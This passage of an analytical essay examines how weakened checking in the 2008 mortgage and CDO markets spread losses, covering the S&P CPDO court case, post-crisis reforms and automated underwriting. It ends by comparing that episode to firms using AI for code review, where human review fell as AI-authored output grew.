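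The notes were constant proportion debt obligations (CPDOs), which the bank ABN Amro invented in 2006, and they contained no mortgages. Investors in effect sold insurance against defaults by the companies in two market indices, for up to 15 times their investment. They earned premiums, but lost money if the market price of the insurance, called the spread, rose after the sale. The design relied on spreads drifting back toward their long-run average. After losses the CPDO could increase its bets up to the 15-times limit, which ABN Amro compared to a gambler doubling the stake after losing. If the CPDO's value fell below 10% of the original investment, it closed and investors lost nearly everything.

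To rate a CPDO, S&P simulated possible future paths of the spread, usually 100,000 of them. A AAA rating required that fewer than 0.728% of the paths end in default. ABN Amro employed two former S&P staff and knew how the agency would probably test the product, so the bank could look in advance for assumptions that would pass. The table gives the three most disputed assumptions.

| Assumption | ABN Amro proposed | S&P had first considered | S&P used | Actual figure |
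|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at the start | 0.36% | Not reported | 0.36% | About 0.36% at first, 0.29% by the end of October 2006 |
| Long-run average spread | 1.00% | 0.72% | 0.40% for one year, then 0.80% | Just over 0.50% |
| Volatility of the spread | 25% | 35% | 15% | About 28% |

High volatility could wipe out the CPDO before spreads returned to their average. S&P first assumed volatility of 35%, the figure it had used for another product based on the same indices, but the CPDO could not get an AAA rating at that level with ABN Amro's other assumptions. ABN Amro then told S&P in five written messages that actual volatility had averaged 15%. S&P believed this and did not calculate the figure itself, although Jagot found that it could easily have done so.

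S&P's rating committee did question the assumed long-run spread of 1%, which was about double the historical average and improved the CPDO's results in the simulations. The committee insisted on testing lower spreads, but combined them with the false 15% volatility, which was a worse assumption than the one it was correcting. Even then, the CPDO passed only because S&P assumed that spreads would stay at 0.40% for one year. It would have failed if they had stayed there for two. Jagot could find no rational basis for choosing one year, except that it produced the AAA rating.

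The judge concluded that S&P could not reasonably have given the rating without the mistake about volatility. That is much stronger evidence of cause than the inquiries had, because the simulation could be rerun with a different volatility figure.

By October 2006 S&P had recognized that the 15% volatility figure was too low and that the fall in spreads had also hurt the CPDO. On October 31 it still gave an AAA rating to the version that the councils later bought, without running the model, on the grounds that this version was a copy of an earlier one. The senior analyst involved wrote that the ratings "had nothing to do with the model!" S&P failed to calculate the volatility for lack of effort. It was also short of independent expertise, since it had not finished building its own CPDO model and was using one adapted from ABN Amro's.

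### Whether the councils should have checked

Local Government Financial Services (LGFS), a firm that had long taken deposits from councils, sold them about A$16 million of the notes. LGFS had lost much of its business to competitors selling CDOs and needed a product to compete with them. Jagot found that it failed to disclose this conflict of interest. The AAA rating and LGFS's involvement were decisive for every council. S&P downgraded the notes to BBB+ in February 2008, when they had already lost more than 60% of their value. LGFS then had to sell its own notes because its investment policy did not allow the lower rating. The councils got back less than 10% of their money that October.

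Jagot rejected the defendants' argument that the councils were partly to blame for their losses. She also found that LGFS was not partly to blame for the losses on its own purchase of these notes, although it was a financial firm and had misunderstood important features of an earlier version.

On appeal in 2014, S&P accepted that the rating was flawed but argued that it owed investors no duty of care. It had no contract with them and did not know who they were, and it said that anyone in the world might act on a published rating. *Liability of Credit Rating Agencies Confirmed by Federal Court on Appeal* (Clarke and Edwards, 2014) explains that the judges disagreed because S&P knew the size of the issue and the minimum purchase, so it could work out that there would be at most 80 investors, and it knew they would rely on the rating. The judges also found that the investors had no means of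 second-guessing it. They dismissed the appeals but made S&P, ABN Amro and LGFS each liable for all of the councils' losses, whereas Jagot had made each responsible for a third (Naharnet, *Australian Court Upholds Landmark S&P Derivatives Case*). The Federal Court of Australia's *Summary of Decisions of Interest* describes Jagot's judgment as probably the first against a rating agency for negligence and misleading conduct.

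Clarke and Edwards, both lawyers, worry that the decision rewards investors who made no attempt to assess the risk of default, and encourages others to rely on ratings even more. They suggest that investors who can't assess a product should pay an adviser who can, or buy something else. The councils could have bought something else, but hiring an adviser is a less convincing remedy here because two of them already had a contract with LGFS for financial advice. The appeal judges said the councils' witnesses "did not know what they did not know", according to Banking Day's *Councils clear to collect on CPDO claims*.

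Some investors did know that mortgage securities were getting worse. The fund manager PIMCO ran one of the largest CDO management businesses in the US, but during the boom it stopped managing new deals, partly for this reason, and gave up the fees. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness* quotes Scott Simon, a PIMCO managing director, who told an industry conference that there was "an awful lot of moral hazard in the sector". Simon also thought the rating agencies' methods were too lenient for new kinds of loans with little or no track record. PIMCO could afford the staff to reach these conclusions.

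Legal protection for investors without such staff may depend on where they sue. Clarke and Edwards doubted that an English court would so readily accept that an investor could rely entirely on a rating agency to judge default risk. When they wrote in June 2014, the Australian case was the only one in a common-law country in which investors had won damages from an agency for ratings that underestimated the risk of products that failed in the crisis.

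## Where the losses fell

The Australian judges shifted the councils' loss back to the firms responsible for the faulty rating. Without such an order, a loss stays with whoever holds the security when it fails, or spreads to other people. This distinction matters for the oversight externality because a low price may have compensated an investor for the risk, but a worker who lost her job in the recession never took part in the trade.

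### Investors in mortgage securities

Most AAA mortgage securities kept paying, even though Moody's downgraded most of those issued in 2006. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, shows that pool losses had to reach about 23% on average before AAA subprime bonds lost anything. In early 2007 most forecasts put subprime losses at 3% to 5%, so losses had to be at least five times the forecast to reach the AAA bonds. The BBB bonds in the same pools were worthless once losses reached 8%, about twice the forecast.

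AAA bonds backed by prime and Alt-A loans had an average cushion of only 6%, because the agencies expected those loans to do better. If the agencies modestly underestimated losses on the loans, those losses could therefore reach AAA investors sooner.

How much AAA investors lost also depended on whether they could wait. Prices fell long before most of these bonds missed a payment, if they ever did. A pension fund could hold a bond trading at 70 cents on the dollar until it paid in full, but a bank that had borrowed overnight to buy the same bond might have to sell it at that price.

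### CDO losses, some of them counted twice

Investors in CDOs did far worse. Cordell and colleagues identified 727 CDOs, totaling $641 billion, that the big investment banks' asset-backed trading desks dealt in from 1999 to 2007. For each tranche, they subtracted the principal investors had received from the original amount. For the 514 CDOs still running in March 2011, they also estimated what the remaining assets were worth. They put total write-downs at $420 billion, or 65% of the amount issued. About 71% of those write-downs had already happened, so errors in the valuations can't change the total much.

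Senior AAA CDO tranches lost 55% on average, junior AAA tranches lost 80%, and all lower-rated tranches lost more than 90%. CDOs from 1999 to 2003 lost between 20% and 29%, and those from 2007 lost 84%.

The BBB subprime bonds that filled many CDOs could get into trouble even if house prices didn't fall. In 2005 analysts at Lehman Brothers wrote that new BBB subprime bonds risked a downgrade if house price growth slowed to 5% by the end of that year.

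Cordell and colleagues found that 5,496 BBB subprime bonds appeared 36,901 times in the 727 CDOs. A CDO could own part of a bond, or sell insurance on it through a credit default swap and earn premiums until the bond failed. In this way, $64 billion of BBB subprime bonds became $140 billion of CDO assets.

Part of the $420 billion in write-downs was someone else's profit, because $201 billion of the assets in the 727 CDOs consisted of insurance they had sold on mortgage bonds. Suppose a $10 million BBB bond fails completely, and CDOs have sold $20 million of insurance on it. The bond's owner loses $10 million and the CDOs' investors lose $20 million, but the buyers of the insurance gain $20 million. The homeowners behind the bond failed to repay only $10 million. CDOs also held each other's bonds, so a single mortgage loss could appear in the write-downs of two CDOs.

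The $420 billion is therefore a fair measure of what CDO tranches lost, but it overstates the net loss across all parties. With the insurance, investors could also lose more on a careless loan than the amount lent, because any number of people could bet on whether the borrower would repay.

### Losses that banks kept

Banks that sold CDOs had trouble finding buyers for the lower tranches. Other CDOs took between 58% and 74% of the tranches rated BBB to AA, and the Inquiry Commission found that the dealers were left with the rest. Many dealers also kept the safest slices, which they called super-senior. The credit analyst Simon Adamson, quoted in Euromoney's *CDOs*, wrote that the market had considered these slices "virtually risk-free". By October 2007 they accounted for most of the write-downs banks were forecasting.

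Citigroup eventually wrote down $34.1 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities, UBS $21.8 billion, Morgan Stanley $7.8 billion and Bear Stearns $2.3 billion, according to industry figures that Cordell and colleagues cite. These four banks had also sold the worst CDOs, after adjusting for assets and structure. Morgan Stanley's CDOs lost 8.4 percentage points more than those of smaller dealers. If dealers had knowingly unloaded their worst assets on customers, we would expect the worst CDOs to come from Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which were betting against the mortgage market. The pattern is loose, since only three of the 17 large dealers differed significantly from the small ones, and Merrill Lynch ranked ninth despite heavy write-downs. But it suggests the banks selling the worst CDOs mostly believed in them, and it fits Diamond and Rajan's conjecture about why banks held on to so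 many mortgage securities.

Banks kept a larger amount of risk in a less visible form. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied conduits, companies that banks set up to hold loans and securities off their own balance sheets. A conduit bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off and funded them mostly with asset-backed commercial paper, debt that it had to repay within 30 days. It borrowed again to repay the old debt. Money market funds were the main lenders. By July 2007 there was $1.3 trillion of this commercial paper in the United States, compared with $940 billion of Treasury bills.

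The funds were willing to lend because the bank behind a conduit usually promised to buy back the paper at full value if nobody else would. The most common promise, a liquidity guarantee, lapsed if the conduit's assets defaulted. But the contracts defined default by measures that change slowly, such as a delinquency rate, so the paper nearly always came due before the guarantee lapsed, and the bank carried almost all of the risk.

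Regulators treated these promises as much safer than loans on the bank's own books and required at most a tenth as much capital. A bank that had to fund $8 of every $100 of ordinary loans with its shareholders' money would need no more than $0.80 for every $100 of assets in a conduit. If those assets lost 5%, the loss would be more than six times that capital.

The capital saving seems to have been a large part of why banks set up conduits. Large banks with less equity relative to their assets set up more of them. The market stopped growing in 2001, when US regulators considered raising the capital requirement, and grew rapidly again after they decided against a significant increase in 2004. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where the rules didn't allow the saving, set up no conduits.

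When the conduits failed, every outside investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. Only 2.5% of the conduits' commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Assuming that the conduits' assets lost 5% to 15% of their value, Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion. The conduits also held assets other than mortgages, so this estimate is not limited to mortgage losses.

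These banks had good reason to examine what the conduits bought, because their shareholders would bear the losses if those assets went bad. Keeping the risk was evidently not enough to make the banks careful while the rules let them hold so little capital against it.

### How doubt became a run

The runs that turned moderate losses into a general crisis began on August 9, 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds, saying it could no longer value their US mortgage assets. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight asset-backed commercial paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. By December, lenders had cut the amount of this paper outstanding to $833 billion.

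These lenders could ask for their money back without knowing whether their own conduit held bad mortgages. Cordell and colleagues point out that anyone with the right software could trace a CDO's contents back to the original mortgages, but money market funds, like other owners of very safe debt, had little reason to do so.

The run on conduits pushed their losses back onto the banks, and doubts about the banks then spread to the repo market. In a repo, short for repurchase agreement, a bank sells a bond and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan with the bond as collateral. Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized banking and the run on repo*, give the example of a $100 bond that a bank sells for $80. The $20 difference, called the haircut, protects the lender if the bank fails and the lender has to sell the bond quickly.

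A rise in haircuts forces banks to sell. Suppose a bank owns $100 billion of bonds, has $5 billion of its own money and borrows the other $95 billion through repos at a 5% haircut. If lenders start to demand 20%, the same $5 billion can support only $25 billion of bonds, so the bank has to sell $75 billion or find new capital. If other banks are selling too and the price of the bonds falls by 5%, the bank loses all its own money, even if every bond would have paid in full.

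Gorton and Metrick's index of haircuts, which leaves out US Treasury securities, rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008, and lenders stopped accepting some kinds of collateral. They also examined 392 securitized bonds and related assets, many of which had nothing to do with housing. The interest premium on those unrelated assets followed the gap between the rate banks charged each other for unsecured loans and a nearly riskless rate, rather than the ABX index of subprime securities. That gap widens when lenders worry that banks will fail. Doubts about the banks had begun with mortgages, and this pattern suggests that those doubts spread the trouble to the rest of the credit market.

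Gorton and Metrick say their evidence shows only correlation. A general fear of recession could have raised both the premium on other assets and the worry about banks. A higher haircut also doesn't measure how much lending stopped. ICMA, a trade association for firms in the bond markets, goes further and says there are "fundamental flaws in the calibration of their model". The evidence for the commercial-paper run is stronger, since the amount of paper outstanding directly measures the fall in lending there.

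Careless lending doesn't by itself cause a run, but the lenders who withdrew from conduits in August 2007 were reacting to doubts about mortgage assets, and every unchecked loan made those doubts more reasonable. Gorton and Metrick, by contrast, set aside the quality of mortgage underwriting, saying that poor underwriting implies nothing about contagion.

### People outside the trade

The amount taxpayers eventually paid for the government rescues of 2008 does not fully measure the risk they carried. If a bank has a 5% chance of repaying none of its $100 billion of debt, a government guarantee on that debt is worth $5 billion to the bank, even if the government never pays anything.

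Other outsiders bore losses but had no claim on anyone. A foreclosed house that stands empty or sells cheaply can reduce the value of nearby houses, including those whose owners have never missed a payment. A bank that has lost much of its capital on CDOs has less to lend, so it may turn away a borrower it would have accepted two years earlier. Workers in industries unrelated to housing lost their jobs when spending and credit shrank.

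The best-known estimate of the total damage is in *How bad was it?* (Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum, 2013), a staff paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. It estimates that the crisis cost the United States 40% to 90% of one year's output, which is $6 trillion to $14 trillion, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Costs and Consequences of the Financial Crisis*, the paper's main method was to compare actual output with what output would have been without the crisis. GAO's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), a report by Congress's auditors, reviewed several studies of lost output and found a similarly wide range, from a few trillion dollars to over $10 trillion.

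Estimates of lost output vary widely, mainly because nobody can observe how the economy would have done without the crisis. Suppose output falls 6% below its expected path. If the gap closes by one percentage point a year, the total loss is 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1, or 21% of a year's output. If the gap never closes, the loss reaches 90% of a year's output after 15 years. The expected path is also a guess. A path based on the boom years may include growth that depended on rising house prices and could not have lasted, which would make the estimated loss too high.

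Measuring lost output also misses some of the harm. Atkinson and colleagues mention the skills people lose during long unemployment and, in a passage quoted by ThinkAdvisor (2013), worse mental and physical health. They add that well-being fell among people who kept their jobs as well as those who lost them. The paper's press release, the Dallas Fed's *Bottom-line cost of 2007–09 financial crisis* (2013), says that counting such effects could raise the cost above a full year's output.

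Even the lowest Dallas figure is about 14 times the write-downs on CDOs. If the crisis caused most of the lost output, most of the cost fell on people who had never bought, sold or rated a mortgage security. But some of the loss would have happened without a run, because a fall in house prices makes households poorer and puts builders out of work. Some of it also fell on the shareholders of the banks that had made the mistakes.

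### The part that weaker checking caused

None of these totals separates out the cost of weaker screening. Atkinson and colleagues assume that the crisis caused the losses they count, and the crisis itself had many causes. Dividing the total among those causes is hard because a run either happens or doesn't. The invented figures below show the loss on a pool of mortgages under different conditions.

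| | House prices hold up | House prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders check carefully | 2% | 7% |
| Lenders check less | 4% | 10% |

Suppose that short-term lenders run when losses pass 8%. Either careful checking or steady house prices would have prevented the run, so weaker checking and falling prices are each responsible for its whole cost, and their shares add up to 200%. If lenders instead run when losses pass 6%, falling prices alone are enough to start the run, and careful checking would only have reduced losses on the mortgages by three percentage points. For the same loans, weaker checking could therefore account for all of the wider damage or almost none of it, depending on a threshold that nobody observed.

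The threshold also depended on things mortgage lenders could not control, such as how much banks had borrowed overnight and how little capital they held against their guarantees. One lender's bad loans would rarely have decided whether a run began. Even a lender that kept every loan it made, and so bore the losses, would have had no reason to spend another $1,000 on a check to prevent a run.

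## What changed after the crisis, and what the changes show

After 2008, lawmakers and regulators acted on several explanations of why loan screening had weakened. If sellers had been careless because they kept no stake in their loans, requiring them to keep one should improve the loans. If rules had pushed investors to rely on ratings, removing ratings from the rules should make investors choose more carefully. If lenders had approved bad loans because they didn't ask for proof of income, requiring proof should prevent that.

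The results favor explanations based on incentives. Firms that package loans and insurers that buy mortgage securities both changed their behavior when the rules changed the cost of a bad asset. But this evidence comes from commercial property and insurers' portfolios. There is much less evidence on home lending, where software has taken over more of the checks since the crisis.

### A 5% stake

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the sponsor of a securitization to keep at least 5% of the credit risk without hedging it. The sponsor can keep 5% of every tranche, the lowest tranches worth 5% of the deal's market value, or a mixture (Furfine 2018, *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*).

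These choices give sponsors very different incentives to check loans. In the earlier example, a $100 million pool loses 6% with careful checking and 10% without it. A sponsor with 5% of every tranche bears $200,000 of the extra $4 million loss, while a sponsor with the bottom $10 million bears all of it. The lowest tranches sell for about half their face value, so that $10 million holding makes up about 5% of the deal's market value.

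In commercial mortgage deals, the sponsor can sell the bottom stake to a specialist investor, who must examine every loan in the pool and hold the stake for at least five years. Clayton's clients, by contrast, generally had 10% to 20% of a pool reviewed.

Most home loans are exempt from the risk-retention rule, and American Banker's *Five things you need to know about risk retention* calls the single-family market's exemptions "huge". Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already carry the credit risk on the loans they guarantee, so their deals are exempt as long as the two companies remain under government control with government capital behind them. Qualifying residential mortgages, which meet certain standards, are also exempt. Furfine cites Ioannis Floros and Joshua White, who question why those standards leave out credit scores and loan-to-value ratios when both predict default.

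Furfine therefore studied commercial mortgages, loans on property such as offices, shops and apartment buildings. The rule took effect for them on December 24, 2016. He took 62,155 loans from deals completed between January 2014 and March 2018, and compared those in deals the rule covered with those in exempt deals guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. The table shows the averages. Income cover is the property's income divided by the loan payments, so a higher figure means a safer loan.

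| | Covered loans, before | Covered loans, after | Exempt loans, before | Exempt loans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 4.66% | 4.75% | 3.96% | 3.90% |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 65.2% | 61.2% | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| Income cover | 1.81 | 2.01 | 1.65 | 1.55 |

After adjusting for loan differences and market conditions, Furfine estimates that the rule lowered loan-to-value ratios by 3.6 percentage points and raised income cover by 0.26. It also raised interest rates by 0.47 percentage points, or $47,000 a year on a $10 million loan. The interest-rate estimate is the least certain, because the unadjusted averages imply a rise of only 0.15 points. About a third of the improvement in income cover relative to exempt loans came from a decline in cover on the exempt loans.

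Lending less against each building is safer, but it doesn't show that lenders checked more carefully. A better test is whether covered loans went bad less often than exempt loans with the same recorded figures. Furfine found that they were 4.8 percentage points less likely to have a problem by June 2018, but he calls this evidence preliminary. The loans were young, and about 80% of the problem loans were on a watchlist but still up to date. The estimated reduction is also larger than the share of all loans with a problem, 4.6%, so it is plausible only if problems were concentrated among the covered loans.

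Among apartment loans, loan-to-value ratios fell only where the sponsor had made the loan itself. This directly supports the incentive explanation, because lenders that sold their loans to a sponsor kept no stake under the rule. Another result fits the explanation less well. Sponsors with different forms of stake had similar loans overall, although a stake that absorbs losses first should encourage more care than a share of every tranche. With only 63 covered deals to compare, Furfine may have been unable to detect a difference.

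Later studies of commercial mortgages agree on the direction of the effect. *Risk Retention Rules and the Issuance of Commercial Mortgage Backed Securities* (2024) found fewer defaults and less shopping for ratings after the risk retention rule, but also slower credit growth. Sah and Singh (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Retention Rules on CMBS Loan Underwriting*, found a significant effect on underwriting in deals from 2010 to 2019.

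A fixed stake may also give investors less information. Before the crisis, riskier commercial pools had larger bottom tranches, so investors could infer something about the loans from the size of the bottom tranche. After the rule, nearly all the bottom stakes were between 10.0% and 10.6% of face value.

The economist Paul Willen disputes the diagnosis, arguing that financial firms had too much exposure to real estate before 2008 and that making them keep more would be a mistake. The banks that kept their own CDOs are strong evidence for this view. A stake gives a firm a reason to look for bad loans, but if the firm is wrong about house prices, the stake doesn't help and concentrates the losses in the firm. The most relevant evidence on home loans predates the rule. Furfine cites Taylor Begley and Amiyatosh Purnanandam, who found that private mortgage deals with thicker first-loss tranches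 contained better-performing loans. Sponsors chose those tranches themselves, so the result doesn't show that forcing a careless sponsor to keep more would make it careful.

### Insurers without ratings

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to remove reliance on credit ratings from their rules. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, published principles with a similar aim in 2010. Neither stops a pension fund from writing ratings into its own investment guidelines, as the Ohio fund did.

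The state regulators who supervise US insurers had already made the clearest experiment in replacing ratings. Insurers must hold capital against their bonds, and the amount used to depend on each bond's rating. From the end of 2009, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, replaced ratings on private mortgage securities with estimates of expected loss. It bought the estimates for home loans from PIMCO, the fund manager that had stepped back from CDOs during the boom, and a year later began buying estimates for commercial mortgages from BlackRock.

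Under the new calculation, the capital requirement depends roughly on a security's expected loss minus the amount by which the insurer has already marked it down (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020, *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*). Suppose PIMCO expects a security to lose 12% and a life insurer carries it at 90% of face value. The difference is 2%, which puts the security in a category with a 1.3% capital charge. If the difference exceeded 2.95%, the charge would rise to 4.6%.

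Most of these securities had already lost so much value that the difference between their carrying value and their expected value was close to zero. Insurers therefore needed almost no capital for losses worse than expected. For example, an expected loss of 12% might reflect a 30% chance of losing 40% and a 70% chance of losing nothing. An insurer that carries $100 of the security at $88 needs almost no capital, but in the bad case it loses another $28.

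Under the old rules, the wave of downgrades would have quadrupled insurers' capital requirement for mortgage securities in a single year. The new rules saved insurers over $18 billion of capital by 2010. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, estimate that by 2012 the requirement was $3.73 billion and would have been $19.36 billion under the old rules.

Insurers then kept the risky securities. The share of their mortgage securities rated below investment grade rose from 22% in 2009 to 34% by 2015. For their other bonds, which still had ratings-based capital charges, it stayed at about 5%. Life insurers also bought more of the new low-rated mortgage securities, crowding out other investors. In the published version, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) add that insurers with tighter finances were more likely to keep downgraded securities.

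This doesn't prove that ratings were a better measure, because the NAIC changed the measure and cut the capital requirement at the same time. The new estimates were informative, since their correlation with market prices was about 0.8. But they averaged 86% of face value, while market prices averaged 81%.

The jumps in the capital charge provide a cleaner test. Becker and colleagues compared securities just above and below each jump and found that life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell those with the higher charge. Insurers were therefore responding to the charge itself, whoever estimated the risk. This supports the theory that rules can create demand for a label regardless of the information it gives about risk. Insurers now depend on two firms' models for their mortgage securities, which also suggests that replacing the label won't make investors do their own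 analysis.

Regulators may have had a good reason to cut the capital requirement, since forcing insurers to raise capital in 2009 could have made them all sell at once, like the banks in the repo market. Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, found that insurers became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities but could also buy more low-rated ones with large capital savings. Becker and colleagues point out that regulators could have prevented forced sales without giving the same relief to new purchases.

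### Ratings that outsiders cannot see

Insurers have since moved more money into private loans and securities built from corporate loans. Some of these investments have private letter ratings, which the rating agency gives to the issuer and chosen investors but does not publish. The Global Treasurer's *US Treasury and NAIC Regulators Tackle the Private Credit Pivot* (2026) reports a growing push for more transparency about these ratings. In May 2026 the US Treasury and state insurance commissioners agreed to continue their work on private letter ratings, according to S&P Global.

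Theory gives reasons for concern about ratings that few people see. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, the fear of getting caught keeps an agency honest, but with a small audience, fewer people can notice an error. An insurer that wants a low capital charge also gains from a generous rating, so it may not complain. But a large insurer may have negotiated the loan directly and know far more about the borrower than a pension fund knew about a subprime pool.

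Insurance Business' *Global capital revamp puts complex assets and FundedRe in regulators' sights* lists a more structured system for private letter ratings among regulators' proposals. Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026* (2026) says that separate capital charges for securities built from corporate loans are likely to be delayed until 2027. Concern about private letter ratings doesn't show that they are too high. To find out, regulators would have to compare losses on privately and publicly rated debt with the same grades, preferably through a recession.

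### Proof of income, and forecasts that still failed

The Dodd-Frank Act requires mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgment, based on documents, that a borrower can repay. Furfine summarizes a study by Anthony DeFusco and colleagues of how this ability-to-repay rule affected jumbo home loans. Interest rates on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but about 15% of the affected market disappeared. Lenders evidently preferred refusing some loans to charging more for them.

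The lost loans would not necessarily have failed. A documentation rule could stop many sound loans along with the bad ones, as closer checks on borrowers with credit scores below 620 seem to have done.

Default models should have worked once missing documents and careless sellers had mostly gone, if those were the only reasons the models failed before 2008. Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, tested models on mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, using a database that covered 37% to 70% of the US market. They fitted each model to loans from some years, then predicted which loans from other years would fall 90 days behind or worse within two years.

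The predictions could be very inaccurate, both from machine-learning methods and from the traditional statistical model. They continued to fail for loans made after 2008, when there was almost no private securitization. Securitization, which Rajan and colleagues had blamed for the failure of earlier models, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Kiefer and Mayock think the main cause is that the relationship between a borrower's recorded figures and later trouble changes with the economy. A 10% down payment protects a lender well if house prices rise by 5%, but not if they fall by 15%. Using data from both good and bad years generally made the traditional model more stable but did little for one of the machine-learning methods. Proof of income prevents false entries, but it doesn't help a lender predict house prices.

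### More automation, with fewer fixed limits

Mortgage lenders automated more of their work after the crisis. Kiefer and Mayock report that nonbank lenders made 30% of first mortgages in 2007 and 50% in 2015, with much of the growth in high-risk loans guaranteed by the Federal Housing Administration. They also cite a finding that the most automated lenders processed applications about 20% faster than others.

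Valuing the house had been one of the main limits on automation. Federal rules used to require a full appraisal for loans above $250,000 unless an exemption applied, as it did for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In 2016 and 2017, the two companies began waiving appraisals on some loans and relying on earlier appraisals or automated estimates. Regulators raised the threshold to $400,000 in 2019. The new threshold would have exempted 72% of the loans the rule covered in 2017, compared with 56% under the old one.

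Appraisal waivers became much more common during the pandemic, then fell back. In September 2025, 16.5% of Freddie Mac's purchase loans and 11.9% of Fannie Mae's had one, according to the Appraisal Institute (2025), a professional body for appraisers. It also cites an analysis by AEI, a think tank, which found that loans with waivers defaulted less often than other loans with similar loan-to-value ratios. Freddie Mac found the same in a study of its own waivers.

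These results support waivers as the companies have used them. But the companies' software chose the loans, and Freddie Mac says its findings apply only to its own method of choosing. The findings don't show what would happen if it waived appraisals on riskier loans. According to the National Association of Realtors (NAR 2024), the loan-to-value limit for waivers was due to rise in January 2025 from 80% to 90%, or to 97% if someone collected data at the house. Suppose the software values a house at $400,000 when it is really worth $360,000. A borrower with a recorded loan-to-value ratio of 80% owes $320,000, or 89% of the true value, while a borrower recorded at 90% owes $360,000, the full value of the house.

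Mark Calabria ran the federal housing regulator during the pandemic and approved more appraisal waivers as a public health measure. He now objects that the safeguards that came with them are disappearing, according to *FHFA's Massive Expansion of Appraisal Waivers*, an article in the appraisers' trade magazine *Working RE*.

The credit score of 620 also lost much of its importance. It began as guidance on how closely to review applications, but Desktop Underwriter later enforced it as a minimum. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed that minimum for new files from November 16, 2025, so that the software assesses eligibility from all the risk factors together. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025). Mortgage Professional America's *Fannie Mae scraps minimum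 credit score for DU loans* (2025) reported that the housing regulator's director, Bill Pulte, called the change a "small or nothing deal for underwriting".

Many lenders still set their own minimum credit scores, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Feds overhaul credit score rules for conventional mortgages*. But in August 2026 one loan officer told WTOP News that applicants with scores as low as 520 had been approved (*You've Probably Never Heard of the FHFA*). The FHA still requires a human review for borrowers with scores below 620 and high debt-to-income ratios.

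Fannie Mae's announcement also reduced lenders' responsibility for debts that borrowers fail to disclose. If Desktop Underwriter grants relief on a loan, Fannie Mae won't hold the lender to its promises about those debts. The relief excludes mortgage debt, so it doesn't cover the hidden second loans that were common before 2008, and lenders must still look for undisclosed debts and obey the ability-to-repay rule. But a lender now faces less risk if it misses a car loan. Fannie Mae carries that risk itself, so unlike many private securitizers before the crisis, it has a reason to design the software carefully.

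Some of the new automated systems verify a borrower's information as well as assess it. A newer version of Desktop Underwriter can examine 12 months of bank-account data on certain loans. Inventing a year of deposits would be harder for a broker than typing in a higher income, the method the Zippy memo recommended.

Lenders can also now choose which credit score to use. In September 2026 Pulte let all approved lenders use VantageScore 4.0, a rival to FICO, for loans they sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to The Mortgage Reports' *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender* (2026). Competition may lower the price of scores, but if lenders could see both scores and submit the higher one, they could shop for scores as issuers can shop for bond ratings. The FHA uses the lower score when a lender submits both, but the lender can submit just one, according to Money Talks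 News' *FHA Loans Get 2 New Credit Scores in 2027* (2026).

None of these studies measures whether the people who check mortgages have become less skilled since the crisis. The supply of appraisers is one place to look. McNamara (2026), in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, reports that the appraiser workforce is aging and shrinking as a new appraisal form becomes mandatory on November 2, and that some lenders plan to use software waivers and in-house teams to avoid higher fees and delays. Waivers may not have caused the shortage, but if they leave new appraisers with fewer ordinary houses to learn on, lenders will find it harder to get good appraisals of unusual ones.

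## How far the mortgage episode applies to firms that replace human checking with AI

Firms now use AI for checks that their staff used to make, such as reviewing new software, spotting polyps during a colonoscopy and testing a company's accounts. The mortgage episode is a good guide to what might go wrong only if these firms are in a similar situation. Five conditions mattered most in that episode. Lenders that skipped a check could leave someone else with the loss. Investors couldn't see how much checking a lender had done. Brokers could game the rules that decided which loans passed. Many firms relied on the same few models, so they made the same mistakes at the same time. And people who had never bought or sold a mortgage paid for part of the damage.

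The evidence on AI is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others. The most detailed evidence comes from software development, because programmers' tools record who reviewed each change and what they wrote.

### A company that doubled its output of code

A programmer usually proposes a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI. The company met the target in the tenth month, when it was labeling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

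The total volume of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 by April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, people reviewed about 211 of these, up from 89, and commented on about 65, up from 39. But the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, and approved without comment about twice as many as before. Rating agencies had a similar problem when the number of CDOs grew faster than their staff.

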